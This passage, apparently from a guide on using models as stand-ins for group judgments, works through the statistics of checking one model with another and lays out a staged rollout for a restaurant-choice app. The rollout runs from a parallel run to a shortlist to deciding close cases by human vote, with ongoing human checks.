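Suppose a stand-in model predicts a group's yes-or-no verdict correctly in 90 of 100 cases, and a second model, also right in 90, checks it. The check works best if the second model is right in all ten cases that the stand-in gets wrong. Its own ten mistakes then fall on cases where the stand-in was right, so it flags 20 errors, half of them false alarms. The correlation between these flags and the stand-in's true errors is 0.67. The largest possible saving in human labels is the square of that correlation, or 44 per cent, even if the second model's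 checks are free and unlimited. A designer who tests one stand-in with another should therefore still plan to collect more than half of the human answers that would be needed without the second model.

Correcting the average also can't fix a bad choice for a particular group, because subtracting 0.30 from every restaurant's predicted rating leaves them in the same order. The correction applies only to the kind of case that people rated. To learn how satisfied groups are with the restaurants a system chose, the designer needs people to rate chosen restaurants, because the chosen restaurant's predicted score tends to be more inflated than the others'.

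### Putting a model into use

The developer of a restaurant app could start with a parallel run. Two hundred groups choose where to eat as they normally would, while the model makes a separate choice for each group that nobody sees. Before choosing, each member privately rates the options and says how fair each would be to the group. The developer can then compare the model's predictions with the answers of the people affected by the decision, which none of the outsider studies could do. It helps to write down in advance which results would stop the launch, such as more than 10 per cent of decisions changing, or accuracy for any subgroup falling below a fixed level.

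In a parallel run, when the model and the group choose different restaurants, the group eats at its own choice, so nobody learns how the model's choice would have turned out. To find out, some groups could agree to let a coin flip decide which choice to follow, and rate the evening afterwards.

If the results are good enough, the model can start by drawing up a shortlist. Members vote on three or four finalists and can reject them all. The developer can occasionally add a restaurant picked at random from those the model ruled out. If these restaurants win often, the model is discarding options that people want, an error that could not be detected when nobody saw the rejected drafts and notes.

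The model can then make some decisions alone and refer close ones to the group. Suppose that in the parallel run, the model's first choice had a clear predicted lead in 140 of the 200 groups and matched the group's own choice in 133 of them. In the other 60, where the lead was small, it matched the group's choice in only 36. Letting the model decide everything would have changed 31 decisions. Referring the 60 close cases would have reduced that to seven and spared 70 per cent of the groups a vote. The developer should confirm these figures with new groups, because a cut-off usually performs better on the data used to choose it than on new data.

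Some contested cases won't have a small predicted lead, because a model can be confident and wrong about Carla. Any member should therefore be able to call for a vote without giving a reason. Referring a random 5 per cent of the remaining decisions to people would also keep providing human answers, including on cases where the model seemed sure.

The developer should repeat the checks whenever the model or its prompt changes, because rewording a question changed which shares of treasure the models approved. About 100 cases with stored human answers are enough for a quick first check. An accuracy of 85 per cent would then have a margin of error of about 7 points, so the check will catch a serious failure but could miss a modest decline. Each round of checks also needs some human answers from new groups, because the stored answers become less useful if the developer keeps adjusting the prompt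 to match them, and because people's tastes can change while the model stays the same.
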